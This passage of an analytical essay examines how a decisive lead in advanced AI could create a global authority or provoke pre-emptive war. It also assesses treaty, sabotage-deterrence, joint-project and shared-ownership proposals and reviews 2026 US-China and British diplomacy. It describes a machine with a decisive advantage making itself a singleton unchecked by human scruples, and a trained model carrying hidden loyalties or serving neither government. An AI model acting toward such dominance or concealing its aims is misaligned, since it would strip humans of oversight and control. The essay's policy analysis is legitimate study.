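A superpower strong enough to found a global authority might not have to fight, but rivals that saw its dominance approaching would have most reason to attack while they still could. This is the danger in seeking nuclear primacy. The superpower could reduce their fear by offering generous terms, but once it was dominant nothing would force it to keep them. Bostrom saw this danger in creating a singleton by force, but he also warned that trying to prevent one could sometimes do harm. Both warnings apply to advanced AI, where one country or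 company might gain such a lead without first conquering anyone.

### A decisive lead in AI

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the best-known account of how advanced AI might lead to a global authority without a war. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. A project might gain one by building a machine about as capable as a person, which then helped to improve itself until it was far more capable than anyone. The result would depend on how long this improvement took compared with the leader's head start. In earlier technology races, the second country was usually a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. The leader would probably finish before anyone else began if the improvement took days or weeks,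 but several projects would advance together if it took decades.

The leader could then make itself a singleton. Bostrom asked why the United States had not done this between 1945 and 1949, when it had the only atomic bombs. A human government may hold back because it has scruples, is internally divided, or doubts that it would win with acceptable losses. He thought a machine with a decisive advantage might have none of these reasons.

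The American monopoly is also a test of Fearon's theory. American leaders knew that a Soviet bomb was coming and would greatly weaken their position, yet they did not attack, partly because a war would have been long and expensive. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. A foreseeable shift in power is therefore not enough to cause a war, as Powell's condition also implies.

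AI could bring a larger shift in power than the bomb did. If a rival's chance of winning a war was about to rise from 50 per cent to nearly 100, it would be rational under Powell's condition to fight now, even if the war destroyed almost a third of the prize. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this case. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more to this risk than hidden information does.

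The essay's argument is strong if governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive and can see that it is close, but either condition may not hold. A government that expects AI to spread as quickly as most software would not expect a lasting shift in power, and one that knows little about its rival's progress might not notice in time to attack. Such scepticism or ignorance could prevent a war, but it would not make the technology safer.

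### Four proposals for superintelligence

In 2025 and 2026, several writers proposed arrangements to keep superintelligence from becoming one country's weapon. The proposals differ most in who would hold the computing power, which is the easiest input to advanced AI to count and control.

| Proposal | Who holds the computing power? | Who inspects? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Its present owners, at declared sites | A new technical body and the members' own intelligence services | The members, in the last resort by force |
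| Threatened sabotage | Rival countries and their companies | Each country's spies, perhaps with some agreed inspections | Each country alone |
| Joint project modelled on Intelsat | One multinational project | The member governments | The member governments, with the most power for the leading one |
| Shared ownership of AI companies | Companies with shareholders around the world | Mainly the government of the country where the company is based | That government and its courts |

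The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip of the time, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Members would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

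The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the limit on training, because 16 H100s at typical efficiency would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But 1,600 hidden chips would need only about 18 days and would use roughly 2 megawatts of electricity, no more than many factories. Inspectors could look for them through sales records, power use and informants. This should be easier than finding ten hidden warheads, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The search would get harder each year as better algorithms let people build a more capable model with the same number of operations.

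This treaty would make capture less dangerous because the new body would own no superintelligence for a rival to take over. The main risk for a member would be that its rival secretly built one. If that also left the member with 0.1, then, using the earlier example's numbers, it should join only if the chance of successful cheating is below 12.5 per cent. The institute thought its plan would have worked technically in 2025 but acknowledged that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

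*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed relying on deterrence between countries, which would not require founding a global authority. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it already described the world fairly well, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by building data centres far from cities.

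The main attraction of threatening sabotage is that no country has to trust an authority or give up its own computers. If sabotage works, it also prevents the sudden shift in power that would make war rational. But the threat may be hard to make convincing. Fearon describes how Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 after the Russians underestimated its army. Japan could not prove its strength by explaining how it planned to win, because Russia would have changed its defences. Similarly, if a country reveals a flaw in its rival's data centres to prove that it can attack them, the rival will fix the flaw.

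Sabotage also has a lower threshold than war. Wrecking one data centre demands much less of the attacker than an invasion, so a government might do it to prevent a fairly small shift in power, or because it had misread an ordinary project. The victim would then have to decide whether to retaliate. The stand-off would last as long as superintelligence was possible, because each country would have to keep watching and preparing. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if defending the existing order indefinitely would be a greater burden than trying to eliminate the threat.

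William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought looked to Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a model for a joint AI project. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964, with votes roughly in proportion to investment, and the American member began with 61 per cent. The founders saved time by signing an interim agreement, and a permanent agreement in the early 1970s capped each member at 40 per cent. An AI project could start the same way, with the United States in the lead and its allies gaining a say they would not otherwise have.

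This is a realistic way to bring in America's allies, who have little hope of building the most advanced AI alone. It would be less likely to bring in America's rivals. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat and helped set up a competing network in 1971, and China might do the same with AI. The promise to renegotiate would also be less reliable than it was for Intelsat. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat when satellites were useful but not decisive. If the AI project succeeded during the interim period, the member that controlled it might no longer need the others' agreement to anything. To prevent that, the project would have to give the other members real control of the computers from the beginning, which would make the United States less likely to found it.

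Bostrom's recent proposal, open global investment, stays closest to existing practice. Private companies would keep developing AI, but people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The home government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize foreigners' shares. Bostrom considers this imperfect, but more practical than a new international project if little time is left.

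Shares would give everyone else something if one country came to control superintelligence, but they would not prevent that control. In the earlier example, if dividends raised the value of life under a rival's control from 0.1 to 0.2, the highest risk of capture a state would accept would rise from 12.5 to about 17 per cent. But the home government might be strong enough by then to break its promise to shareholders. Foreign shareholders would rely on the courts of the country they feared, so the arrangement works best between countries that already respect each other's property.

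### Could a machine be the authority?

All four proposals leave people in charge, and people can favour their own country. If neither rival owned it, a superintelligent machine of the kind Bostrom imagined as a singleton could in principle solve the sheriff problem.

Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Wang, who by then led AI at Meta, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

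Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is clear in extreme cases but less clear for a global authority. Checking whether a data centre has broken a treaty is a task, while deciding to cut off its electricity or bomb it is part of governing. If an AI can produce a superintelligence within days, there may be pressure to let a machine do both.

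A machine would not remove the commitment problem. Somebody has to train it, and a rival would suspect them of building in hidden loyalties. The two countries could train it together and examine each other's work, but nobody can yet reliably read a large model's aims from its internal calculations. Each country would also have to consider that the machine might serve neither of them. In the example, that possibility adds to *q*, so a machine would have to be much more trustworthy than a human institution to make joining more attractive.

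### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments have started to discuss these dangers, but none of their recent steps creates an authority that can bind the United States or China. Existing law has large gaps. For example, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the countries that ratify it but does not apply to national defence.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. Late that night the White House published the outcome, which included a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.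 The two governments would also speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a more serious gap: nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

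A quick call over such a channel might still prevent retaliation if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company. But a government that attacked deliberately would also call it an accident. Fearon shows that when a speaker loses nothing by making a statement and may gain by lying, a sensible opponent ignores it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary dismissed Russia's warnings in advance as "blustering". The caller could make the message more believable by making a sacrifice, such as shutting down the agent and letting Chinese experts examine its records.

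The channel therefore helps with hidden information, but only when the caller is believed. It doesn't address the commitment problem, because neither country has given up any computing power or accepted any limit on what it may build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work, and Voice of America reported that no written statement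 released after the talks mentioned it.

It would also be very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the difference between a weapon that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which its owner could change in a minute. If waiting for a human lost battles, each army would have a strong reason to make that change and to suspect that the other already had, as in the gunslingers' problem.

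Britain has proposed the broadest agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
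- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will take over the presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help in testing advanced models.

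The independent checks come closest to the inspections that a global authority would need. Baruch's plan had inspectors with a right of entry and penalties that no great power could veto. The compact as announced has neither. The G20 works by consensus and cannot make law, so each member would have to write the standards into its own law and enforce them against its own companies. The compact is therefore easy to leave, but it is also much easier to join, because a country that agrees to common standards gives up no weapon that a rival could later capture.

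The compact could nevertheless be the first of the small steps that Powell favours. If American and Chinese inspectors spent several years checking laboratories to the same standards, each government would know more about the other's AI and about how impartial a shared inspectorate could be. The difficulty is time. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that the Manchester summit is not until November 2027 and that events could easily upset Burnham's timetable. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law.
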